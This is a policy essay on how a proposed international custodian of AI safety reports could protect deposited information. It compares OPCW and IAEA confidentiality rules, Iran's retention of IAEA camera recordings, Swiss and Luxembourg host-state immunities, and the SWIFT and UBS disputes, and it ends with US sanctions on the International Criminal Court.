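Under the Annex, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks disclosure could damage that state or the operation of the treaty. Where possible, staff must store it in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one site can stay locked up there. Inspectors may not record anything they notice by chance that is unrelated to compliance.

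Each post has a written description of what its holder may read. The organisation must tell a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the Annex separately bans disclosure to unauthorised people without any time limit.

The OPCW also shares more information than the IAEA's rules imply is safe. It routinely gives each state's declarations to all the other members so they can judge whether that state is complying. Recipients must protect the information at the level the OPCW has assigned and, if asked, explain how they are doing so. An AI custodian could also require governments to explain how they protect its reports, and could stop sending reports to any that refused.

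If a state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's Director-General has to investigate promptly. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. But the OPCW is not liable for a breach by its staff. If an inspector leaked a chemical company's process to a competitor, the inspector might be punished, but the company might still receive no compensation from the OPCW.

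Disputes between a state and the OPCW go to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission. Its *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) provide for 20 members, four from each of the treaty's five regional groups, who serve in a personal capacity. The commission first offers mediation. If that fails, it can hold a hearing to establish the facts and report on whether there was a breach, who was responsible and how much damage it did. Conciliation and arbitration require both sides' agreement. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists a further revision of the procedures in November 2022.

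Nobody had asked the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission to resolve a dispute by May 2016, 19 years after its creation (OPCW, 2016). It was still preparing for one in May 2024, when the OPCW's deputy head welcomed members to another yearly session (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). This could mean that the rules work well, that states settle complaints privately, or that they would rather not draw attention to a secret by arguing about it. An unused commission is weak evidence for copying the model, though having one would be a small burden for an AI custodian.

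The OPCW has had serious leaks. In 2019, leaked internal documents cast doubt on its finding of a probable chlorine attack in Douma, Syria. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an investigation, which concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Supporters of the two men regarded them as whistleblowers. Arias replied that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

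An AI custodian could easily face a similar case. One of its analysts might believe that her superiors had played down a dangerous test result to keep a developer's cooperation, and strict secrecy rules would leave her no lawful way to tell anyone outside the custodian. The custodian could give her a confidential route to an independent panel with the power to read the file and correct the report. Neither the Annex nor INFCIRC/153 provides for such a route.

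### Proven leaks and unproven accusations

News organisations have repeatedly published information from the IAEA's confidential reports. The harder question is usually who gave it to them.

*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) examines a leak from November 2012, when the Associated Press published a graph, apparently from Iran, with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. The Associated Press said it got the graph from officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme. Hibbs, a safeguards specialist, thought the IAEA had probably seen and evaluated the graph before the leak. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, would neither confirm nor deny this. If the Associated Press described its source accurately, the leak came from a government and not from the IAEA's staff.

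Hibbs connects the leak to a change in how the agency works. After it emerged in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from inspectors, the agency began to use more information from third parties, including other states' intelligence services. Governments often degrade photographs before handing them over, to hide how they got them, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate. Russian diplomats complained of "intelligence-driven" safeguards, and Iran's ambassador said Western countries wanted to use the system to enter other states' national security domain. Hibbs thought that the agency had good reasons for the change, but that states would cooperate only if they trusted it to handle such material carefully.

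Leaks of Board reports were routine by 2020. Early that December, for instance, Reuters reported from a confidential agency document that Iran planned to install three more cascades, or linked groups, of advanced centrifuges underground at Natanz. Such reports clearly reached journalists before the agency released them. But every member state could read them, so the press coverage does not prove that an agency employee leaked them.

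Iran formally complained on 4 February 2021. In its letter, Iran said it had raised the same problem in September 2005, when it asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attack on its nuclear sites. The 2021 complaint had four main parts.

- The Director General's reports and briefings contained too much detail, such as quantities of nuclear material in grams.
- The agency distributed the reports through a website called GovAtom. Iran said that more than 1,000 people had access, including diplomats who had left their posts but still had active accounts.
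- The Board published reports without Iran's consent.
- Former officials disclosed what they had learned at the agency. The letter named a former head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen, but did not identify any particular secret he had revealed.

In a letter, Iran asked the IAEA to send the reports only to Board members, stamp them "confidential", and consider creating a commission like the OPCW's. The agency circulated the letter at Iran's request, and the circular contains no answer to the accusations.

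Iran's objection to publication has a clear basis in its safeguards agreement, which requires the consent of the states concerned before the agency publishes summarised information. The number of GovAtom users is Iran's own claim, but a thousand readers would be a lot for any secret document, and closing old accounts is basic security. The complaint about detail is less convincing, because the agreement lets the Board have specific information where the agency's work requires it, and a Board deciding whether a state can quickly enrich uranium for a bomb needs to know how much uranium the state has. Iran also had an obvious interest in other governments knowing less.

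There is better evidence of a breach in the opposite direction, to the state under inspection. In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare cover stories for inspectors. It relied on nuclear records that Israel stole from Tehran in 2018. The agency's report of May 2025 said there was conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said that this dated from some years earlier, and Iran rejected the accusation. If the agency is right, Iran learned what the inspectors knew. An AI developer with something to hide would want to learn the same from a body that held safety information about it.

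Iran made its most serious accusations against the agency in June 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials said that the agency had prepared the way for the attacks. Iranian media published documents that they said had been captured from Israel and proved that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel later killed.

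Grossi answered that the decision to attack was political and that the agency's report could hardly justify it. He also said the agency had found no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. No one independently confirmed the claim about the scientists' names in the months after the attacks. The killings do not prove it, because Israel had other sources, including the stolen archive and a 2007 UN Security Council sanctions resolution that named two prominent scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi. Israel is widely believed to have killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Abbasi died in the attacks of June 2025.

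Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the law took effect on 2 July. It required inspections to have the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and guarantees for the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. The last inspectors left two days later. Some returned in late August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. After the UN restored its sanctions, the Board demanded on 20 November that Iran account for its enriched uranium without delay. Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement over. By then, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for five months. The stock included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

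Iran could therefore stop supplying information without having to prove a leak, which was a far more powerful remedy than arbitration. An AI custodian that relied on voluntary deposits would be even more exposed to this, since a developer could withdraw without breaking any treaty. The custodian could discourage false accusations by keeping tamper-proof logs of who had read each file, which an outside auditor could examine after a complaint. The logs would not help once a report had gone to governments, or against intelligence services like those that infiltrated UN inspections in Iraq and tried to hack the OPCW.

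### The camera recordings that Iran kept

In 2021 Iran and the IAEA tried to preserve evidence without letting the agency see it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency had cameras and other monitoring equipment at places that ordinary safeguards did not cover, such as workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra monitoring if the sanctions remained.

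On 21 February 2021, two days before the law's deadline, Grossi reached a temporary understanding with Iran in Tehran. The equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions in that time, and otherwise erase them. Inspectors would be unable to monitor the workshops in the meantime, but could review the recordings if diplomacy succeeded.

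In May Iran and the agency extended the understanding to 24 June. It expired without another formal extension, and the cameras' storage began to fill. On 12 September Iran agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media. The recordings would stay in Iran under the seals of both the agency and Iran's atomic energy organisation. Joint seals let each side detect whether the other had opened a container, but they gave the agency no way to obtain the recordings.

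By then the record was already incomplete. In June, sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj had destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another. When Iran showed inspectors the remains, the storage unit from the destroyed camera was missing. Iran then suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras to spy on the workshop, which Grossi called absurd. For months Iran refused to let the agency install new cameras. The agency showed journalists in Vienna one of the cameras to explain why it could not transmit pictures from the site, and Iran accepted replacements in December.

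The arrangement ended in June 2022. On 8 June the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran started removing the equipment, including 27 cameras. The recordings stayed in Iran, and the agency still did not have them when it reported to the Board three years later. By then it had concluded that it could not work out how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. Some cameras went back in 2023, but the agency did not get access to their recordings either.

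The arrangement protected Iran's secrets from the agency and its member states. It failed as a way to preserve evidence for later use, because Iran controlled the recordings, had the most to lose from them, and could not be forced to release them. Meeting the condition for release also depended on the United States, which had not signed the understanding.

An AI developer might similarly propose to keep sealed logs of a model's behaviour and release them to a custodian only after a serious incident. It would be better to give the custodian an encrypted copy and split the key, so that neither the custodian nor the developer could read the logs alone. In case the developer refused to give up its part of the key, an independent arbitrator could hold a third part, and any two of the three would unlock the logs. The custodian would still have to check that the logs were complete and genuine before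 the developer encrypted them, which the IAEA's own cameras were designed to ensure. Splitting the key would not stop a court from demanding the developer's original logs.

### Protecting a state or protecting a company

The IAEA's rules protect a state's information from other states. There is no reason to keep it from the inspected state's own government, which has consented to the agreement, supplied most of the information and usually kept the originals. INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to tell each state what its inspections there have found.

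Companies take part in IAEA safeguards only through their governments. An American nuclear company sends its data to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which passes it to the IAEA and decides whether a sensitive document can stay in the United States. Only the state can request managed access under the Additional Protocol. At the OPCW, only a state or the Director-General can take an alleged breach to the Confidentiality Commission, although the Commission may invite a company to comment if the company has a substantial interest. Neither body helps a company that distrusts its own government.

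If the United States applied this model to AI, a developer would send its August incident report to a federal agency, perhaps the Commerce Department, which would choose what to forward to Geneva. British and Chinese officials might learn that the incident had happened without seeing the technical details, but the US government would see everything. That could be acceptable to a developer worried about foreign spies, but it would not help one worried about prosecution, or an employee who feared that officials would pass her name to her employer.

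The IAEA's system relies on the inspected government's consent to share information, so proposals for an "IAEA for AI" offer less protection from a developer's home state than the comparison might suggest. A custodian could copy, with few changes, the nuclear rules on collecting only the minimum information, limiting access to those who need to know, and examining information on site. It would need new rules to let companies and individuals deposit information directly and to stop the custodian from passing it to their own government without the depositor's consent.

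Governments accepted nuclear safeguards partly because each wanted assurance about its rivals, and they might accept a limited version of the new rules for the same reason. The United States could promise not to demand American developers' files from the custodian if China made the same promise about Chinese developers' files and each country received the custodian's general findings about the other's systems. Washington would give up little by making this promise for documents it could get from the developer anyway. Governments would probably resist the promise most strongly for employees' disclosures and the custodian's own analysis, although it would matter most for these materials.

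## Switzerland, Luxembourg and other host countries

A custodian's office and servers have to be in some country, wherever its member states are, and that country's police can reach them first. People often suggest Switzerland because it is neutral and Geneva already hosts the ICRC and dozens of intergovernmental organisations, but a custodian based there gets special protection only if the Swiss government grants it.

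### What the Swiss government can grant

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lets the government make a body's premises, archives, documents and correspondence inviolable, and protect the body from lawsuits and the enforcement of judgments. The government can also exempt the body from taxes and its foreign staff from the usual entry and residence rules. The government decides case by case how far the protection goes, and can limit it to a fixed period.

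No organisation has a right to any of this. It must work without profit for an internationally useful purpose, be active in international relations, and have a presence that is "of special interest to Switzerland". It must also belong to one of the categories in the Act. Besides ordinary intergovernmental organisations, four of these might suit a custodian of AI safety information:

- a secretariat that states have created by treaty to carry out tasks under that treaty;
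- an "international institution", which has a structure like an intergovernmental organisation's, does work that governments normally do, and can point to international recognition, for example in a treaty, a UN resolution or a joint policy document from several states;
- a "quasi-governmental" organisation, which operates in at least two countries and whose members are mostly states, public-law organisations or bodies performing governmental functions;
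- an independent commission, which examines a question of international importance for a limited time.

Several of these routes do not require a new treaty. National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could probably found a quasi-governmental organisation together. Switzerland could set up an independent commission itself, but the commission would need broad political and financial support from other countries. A commission could start soonest, but the information deposited with it would have to move to another protected body when its mandate ended.

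The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, makes the decision. It normally negotiates an agreement with the organisation, according to its *Federal Council approves amendment to Host State Ordinance*. For an agreement lasting a year or more, it must first consult the canton where the organisation will have its seat and the neighbouring cantons. It must also ensure that the organisation has a satisfactory way of settling disputes with contractors and with staff who have immunity. An employee whose name the custodian had leaked might therefore have a way to claim compensation.

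The Federal Council monitors how the organisation uses its immunities and can revoke them for abuse. Swiss headquarters agreements also commonly let the Council take precautions to protect the country's security. If a deposited report described how an AI system could break into the Swiss power grid, the government would have a good reason to want the details, and a loosely worded security clause might let it argue that it could take them. The agreement could instead require the custodian to warn the Swiss authorities of such a danger, while stating that no precaution may include opening the archive.

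Financial help can also make an organisation dependent on its host country. Switzerland can offer protected organisations premises, staff, grants, and interest-free building loans repayable over up to 50 years. It can also suspend its subsidies, or demand money back, if an organisation ignores a warning and fails to do its job. A custodian that received most of its budget from the Swiss government would find it hard to refuse a Swiss request, even if its agreement protected its archives.

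### What an ordinary foundation gets

The Swiss Federal Assembly expressly excluded international non-governmental organisations from these immunities, including those set up as Swiss foundations. They can still receive subsidies, and other laws can exempt them from tax and simplify the procedures for hiring foreigners.

If Swiss prosecutors seized the August incident report, the foundation could ask them to seal it until a judge decided whether they could read it, but the judge would apply ordinary Swiss law. Article 271 would not stop Swiss officials from collecting the report at another country's request.

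A foundation can later gain protected status, as the Global Fund did. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, is also a Swiss foundation and signed a headquarters agreement with the government in 2009. Governments sit on Gavi's board and provide most of its money. A foundation funded and run by AI developers would have more trouble showing that it did governmental work. Such a foundation would be wise to refuse the most sensitive deposits until it had a headquarters agreement.

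### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia borders Russia and keeps many of its public records only in digital form. In 2007, a wave of cyberattacks disrupted its government websites, banks and newspapers. Estonia wanted copies of its records stored where an attacker or occupier could not reach them. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets for backup abroad, including the court system's files and the land, business and population registers.

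Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on 20 June 2017 for Luxembourg to host Estonian data. The text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill by which Luxembourg's parliament approved it. No Luxembourg official may enter Estonia's part of the data centre without permission, except in a fire or similar emergency. The agreement treats everything Estonia stores there as Estonian archives, which nobody may search or seize, and makes the equipment immune from legal process. Luxembourg must protect the rooms as well as it protects its own.

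Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, did not apply, although the agreement between the two countries borrows heavily from it. Laura Kask, a lawyer who worked on the project for Estonia, says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out whether the Convention covered servers. Monaco followed with its own data embassy in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

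A data embassy protects a state's data from the host country, but not from the state itself. An Estonian court can still order an Estonian official to retrieve a file from Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. If the American government kept incident reports in a data embassy there, American courts would have as much power over the officials in charge as they do now.

A custodian is not a state, so it could not sign the same agreement that Estonia signed with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia might offer the custodian space on its servers, but the agreement would then treat the deposits as Estonia's archives, and the custodian would depend on Estonia's government. The agreement also gives no immunity to people, so a technician living in Luxembourg who had seen a deposited report could not rely on the agreement to avoid questioning.

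The termination provisions in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg would be more useful to copy. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then give the archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify one, as might happen after an invasion, Luxembourg must protect the archives as it does its own until a legal representative can collect them. A custodian of AI safety information could need a similar rule if its members quarrelled and two rival directors claimed the files.

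### The ICRC's delegation in Luxembourg

In November 2022 the ICRC opened its Delegation for Cyberspace in Luxembourg to test ways of protecting data and providing digital services to people in war zones (ICRC, *Luxembourg*). The agreement behind it adapts Estonia's protections for a non-state body. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025) explain in *Inviolability in the digital era* that the agreement's definitions of data systems and equipment follow the Estonian text. Both are ICRC lawyers, so they have an interest in reading the agreement's protections broadly.

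The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022) reproduces the agreement, which the parties signed on 1 June 2022. It goes well beyond a locked server room. Luxembourg promises

- to treat as inviolable all documents and data that the ICRC owns, uses or holds, wherever they are;
- not to interfere with them "by cyber means", which would include hacking;
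- not to allow the use of ICRC documents in legal proceedings without its written consent;
- not to make staff or outside experts testify about their official work, even after they leave;
- to exclude ICRC data from any agreement it makes with another country on sharing data for criminal investigations; and
- to warn the ICRC of cyberattacks on its systems in Luxembourg.

The word "holds" would cover deposits that still belong to a developer, as in the UN Convention. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that cloud data also stay protected as long as the organisation has some control over them. They cite the legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who define control as the ability to read, change and delete data or transfer them. A custodian that could not read an encrypted deposit without the developer's part of the key might fail that test, so its treaty should protect everything it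 stores, including data it cannot read.

Raab-Gray and Marelli add that inviolability obliges the host country to leave the files alone and to protect them from others. They think that servers rented solely for one organisation might count as its premises, but space on a machine shared with other customers would not. The data would be inviolable in both cases, but renting separate machines would give a custodian a stronger claim that the police may not enter the server room.

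The promise to exclude ICRC data from later agreements is especially valuable, because a host might otherwise sign a broad data-sharing treaty with the United States without realizing that it covered the custodian. But like any headquarters agreement, this one binds only the host.

An AI custodian would also struggle to obtain all the protections Luxembourg gave the ICRC. The agreement's preamble describes the ICRC as the only entity with a privilege under international law against disclosing its information in court. Luxembourg could still promise a custodian the same protections by treaty, but it would have to justify them on other grounds. The agreement took effect on 5 September 2023, about ten months after the delegation opened. A custodian that accepted deposits during such a gap would be relying on the host's goodwill.

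The choice of Luxembourg annoyed some people in Switzerland. Digital Watch's *ICRC moves cyber hub to Luxembourg*, which summarises an investigation by the Swiss magazine Republik, says there was no major legal reason to go elsewhere, since Swiss immunity law is flexible. Switzerland had recognised the ICRC's international legal personality in a headquarters agreement, reprinted in ICRC's *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross* (1993). Swissinfo's *Switzerland and ICRC update HQ accord to boost ‘capacity for action’* reports that the two later updated that agreement to protect documents, archives and communications better. A second host is still useful in practice, because if one country withdraws its protection, the organisation already has staff and equipment in the other.

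### SWIFT moves its data

SWIFT, the Belgian payments network, tried to protect its data by moving it. Until the end of 2009, its centres in the Netherlands and Virginia held copies of the same messages between banks. After September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed messages from the Virginia centre and searched them for payments to terrorists. The New York Times revealed the secret programme in June 2006, causing an outcry in Europe.

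SWIFT decided in 2007 to open a centre in Switzerland. From January 2010 it stored messages between European banks only in the Netherlands and Switzerland, so the US Treasury could no longer get them from Virginia. American officials negotiated with the European Union instead. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, but approved a revised one in July. American access resumed when the revised agreement took effect on 1 August, after a gap of about seven months.

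The new agreement covered messages stored in the European Union. The United States did not need Switzerland's consent, because the Dutch centre had the same messages as the Swiss one. Similarly, if a custodian kept readable copies in both Geneva and Amsterdam, a government seeking them would need the cooperation of only one host country.

Moving the data did lead to treaty limits on access to it. Europol, the EU police agency, must check that a Treasury request is narrow enough before SWIFT may comply. Analysts can search the messages only for terrorism cases, and an EU overseer in Washington can block searches. SWIFT had won some safeguards earlier, but those were not in a treaty. If a custodian's host had similar bargaining power, it might negotiate limited access to incident reports instead of losing all control over them. That would be tolerable for technical facts but not for an employee's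 name, which loses its protection the first time anyone reads it.

### UBS and Swiss bank secrecy

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, had helped American clients hide money from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Swiss law made it a crime for the bank's staff to reveal clients' information. On 18 February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million to avoid prosecution in the United States. The Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over the files of nearly 300 clients immediately, because the regulator feared that an American indictment could destroy the bank.

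The next day the US government asked a court in Miami to make UBS identify the holders of up to 52,000 accounts. Switzerland told the court that it would forbid UBS to comply, and would seize the data if necessary. In August the two governments agreed that the United States would drop its demand and Switzerland would process a request for about 4,450 accounts under an existing tax treaty.

In January 2010 a Swiss court impeded the settlement by ruling that the treaty allowed Switzerland to share information about tax fraud, but not about clients who had merely failed to declare an account. The Swiss government responded by turning the settlement into a new treaty with broader terms. Parliament approved it in June, the court accepted it in July, and the tax authority mostly finished releasing the files over the following months.

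Swiss judges therefore enforced the law even when this embarrassed their government, but the government and parliament could change it. That took about 16 months from the American lawsuit to parliament's approval. If Luxembourg decided to end the ICRC's protection, their agreement would give the ICRC only six months' notice. Estonia's 24-month notice period would have been longer than the whole UBS dispute. A custodian should ask for at least 24 months' notice and the right to move its archive before the protection ends.

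The comparison probably makes Switzerland look weaker than it would be in defending a custodian. UBS had a large American business that prosecutors could threaten, and few people wanted to defend tax evasion. Breaking a headquarters agreement would also alarm the other organisations in Geneva. But the United States can also put pressure on Switzerland itself. In August 2025 it imposed tariffs of 39 per cent on Swiss goods, then agreed in November to cut them to 15 per cent after Swiss concessions on trade and investment. Although that dispute had nothing to do with confidential archives, it suggests that refusing to hand one over could become expensive for Switzerland if the US government cared enough about it.

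### Who still believes in Swiss neutrality

Some governments have reason to doubt the independence of a Swiss institution. Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries during and after the Cold War. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. They weakened the encryption in many of its machines, which let them read customers' messages. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Journalists from the Washington Post and from German and Swiss television revealed the operation in February 2020.

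In November 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto AG. The company's Swiss identity had helped it win customers who would never have bought cipher machines from the United States. A Chinese developer asked to deposit reports in Geneva could reasonably want to know who funds the custodian, who chooses its directors and who built its equipment. A headquarters agreement would not provide this information, but the custodian could publish its sources of money and let technical experts chosen by rival governments inspect its software.

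Russia has objected more openly. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia soon put Switzerland on a list of "unfriendly" states. In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that it was no longer neutral. The Swiss government replied that neutrality means staying out of wars and does not rule out economic sanctions. That is a respectable reading of the law of neutrality, but it does not much help a custodian that needs the cooperation of a government that disagrees.

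Switzerland still has some use as an intermediary despite Russia's objection. Swiss diplomats continued to represent Russia in Georgia, as they had since 2009. A custodian might similarly keep Russia's cooperation on some subjects while losing it on others. No obvious alternative would be more acceptable to Russia, because the 2022 list also included Luxembourg, Austria and Singapore.

### Comparing four hosts

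| Host | Legal tools | Alliances | Main exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | The Host State Act, under which the government can grant immunity without a new law for each body | Neutral, outside the EU and NATO | Dependence on American trade and financial markets |
| Luxembourg | Individual treaties approved by parliament, with detailed protection for servers | EU and NATO member | EU law, requests from allies, a large financial sector |
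| Austria | A 2021 headquarters law and long experience as host of the IAEA | Militarily neutral, but an EU member | EU law, heavy foreign espionage in Vienna |
| Singapore | A law from 1948 under which the president can grant immunity by order | Non-aligned, with close military ties to the United States | Dependence on trade with both the United States and China |

Luxembourg has the best wording for a digital archive. Its NATO membership would matter little to an American developer worried about hackers, but a good deal to a Chinese one. Under its agreement with Estonia, EU law applies alongside international law. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have allowed authorities in one member state to order a service provider in another to produce data for a criminal case. The host country's authorities can object if the data have immunity under local law, so a custodian protected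 by a treaty would be much safer in Luxembourg than a private foundation using a commercial cloud.

Austria would face the same EU rules. It has been neutral since 1955 and joined the EU in 1995. The IAEA has been based in Vienna since 1957, including during the Cold War, which makes Austria's record as a host for rival powers at least as good as Switzerland's. But as an EU member, Austria takes part in the Union's sanctions and can stop new ones only by vetoing them.

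Singapore might be the easiest of the four for Beijing to accept. In April 2025 it brought together AI researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of priorities for safety research. It has also hosted a large Interpol centre since 2015. But it lets the US military use its bases, and it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. Its government has wide security powers, and people there cannot appeal to an international human-rights court as they can in the three European countries. Much of the information's protection would depend on how tightly the custodian's agreement limited those powers.

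On legal grounds, Switzerland seems the best seat for a custodian, and Luxembourg could hold encrypted backups. SWIFT's experience is a warning against keeping readable copies in both countries. If the Luxembourg backup could be opened only with keys held elsewhere, it would protect the custodian from losing its archive without giving another government much to demand. A custodian that needed Chinese deposits from the start might choose Singapore instead, despite its weaker precedents.

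### What Switzerland wants from AI diplomacy

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, its communications minister, Albert Rösti, announced in July (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). These summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 with a focus on safety. The Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) told the government in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) that the Paris summit of February 2025 had shifted the focus away from risk.

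The Geneva summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is organising it. It is expected to cost about six million francs, and the government says sponsors must have no influence (La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026)).

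Rösti said in July that he supports international governance of AI if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)). La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026) reports that his first aim for the summit is to promote Switzerland to AI companies and his second to advance international cooperation. He would rather have the ministers responsible for AI attend than heads of state.

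Some members of every parliamentary group want global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter (2026), *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues proposed a motion that would require the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from the most capable AI systems. The government shares part of their concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still adopt it against the government's advice.

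A custodian could fit Swiss policy better than a treaty regulating AI would. Switzerland wants to act as a fair mediator between the major power blocs, according to SATW's *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with Thomas Schneider, who represents the country in international AI negotiations. A custodian that stored reports from rival countries would serve that aim without telling developers how to build their models. The Swiss government might be less keen if the custodian's warnings embarrassed companies that Switzerland hoped to attract.

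The summit could also help the custodian obtain the recognition that Swiss law requires. If a group of states named the custodian and described its work in a policy document adopted in Geneva, the custodian could cite that document when applying for status as an international institution. The states would not have to agree on a binding treaty first. But nothing the government has announced for June 2027 mentions such a body.

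## Sanctions, hacking and infiltration

A headquarters agreement can keep Swiss police out of a custodian's archive, but it cannot make a software company keep the custodian as a customer or stop a foreign spy from applying for a job there. Governments have used such methods against several international bodies that had legal immunity.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC, based in The Hague, tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not a member and denies that the court has any authority over Americans. It also objects to the arrest warrants the court issued in November 2024 for Israeli officials, including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

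Sanctions forbid other people to deal with the target. Once the US government has listed someone, it freezes their property in the United States, and Americans may no longer give them money, goods or services. Violators risk a large fine, and individuals can face up to 20 years in prison, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. The court's immunity from lawsuits and searches does not help, because the prohibition applies to its bank, its software suppliers and anyone else who assists it.

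The US government first sanctioned Karim Khan, then the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025. In June it sanctioned four judges, whom the Union of European Federalists' *STATEMENT ON THE EU BLOCKING STATUTE* names as Solomy Balungi Bossa, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, Reine Alapini Gansou and Beti Hohler. In August it sanctioned two more judges and both deputy prosecutors, three of them because of the warrants for Israeli leaders and one because of an investigation of American forces in Afghanistan (JURIST's *US imposes new round of sanctions on ICC officials*).

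The US sanctioned two more judges in December, three days after they voted to reject an Israeli appeal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited that vote as one of the reasons (Rubio, *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*, 2025). In August 2026 the US added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer (U.S. State Department, *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat*, 2026). That brought the total to 13 people, including nine of the court's 18 judges, by the court's count (ABC57, *US sanctions ICC president and senior prosecutor*).

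Microsoft and court staff disagree about how Khan lost his email account. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Banks in Britain, his home country, had also blocked his accounts. Microsoft (2025) said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection" and had never stopped serving the court itself.

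In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made the decision. When one MP objected that Microsoft "had to follow" the sanctions, he replied "We did", and said the court could switch its own users on and off (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the court and asked to correct it, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It still maintained that the court decided who had access.

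In both versions, Khan lost his email because of the sanctions. If the court closed the account, it may have feared losing Microsoft's services for everyone else. A custodian whose director was under sanctions might have to make the same choice.

The court's evidence was at risk too. In 2022 the prosecutor's office signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company, for cloud software to store and analyse evidence. The following year it began using a second archive, from a company in Boston. Thorne (2025) pointed out this dependence on US companies in *Artificial Sanctions*, within three weeks of the first listing. The court began backing up its evidence, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

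By September 2026 the International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software, found emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It is not publicly clear whether the court has also moved its evidence off American cloud services.

### Sanctions on the whole court

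The Zoryan Institute reports that in July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign to "systematically disable" the court's ability to operate. On 9 October the US government sanctioned the court itself. The sanctions cut it off from American banks and technology companies and from using dollars, though American businesses have six months to end their dealings with it (Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*).

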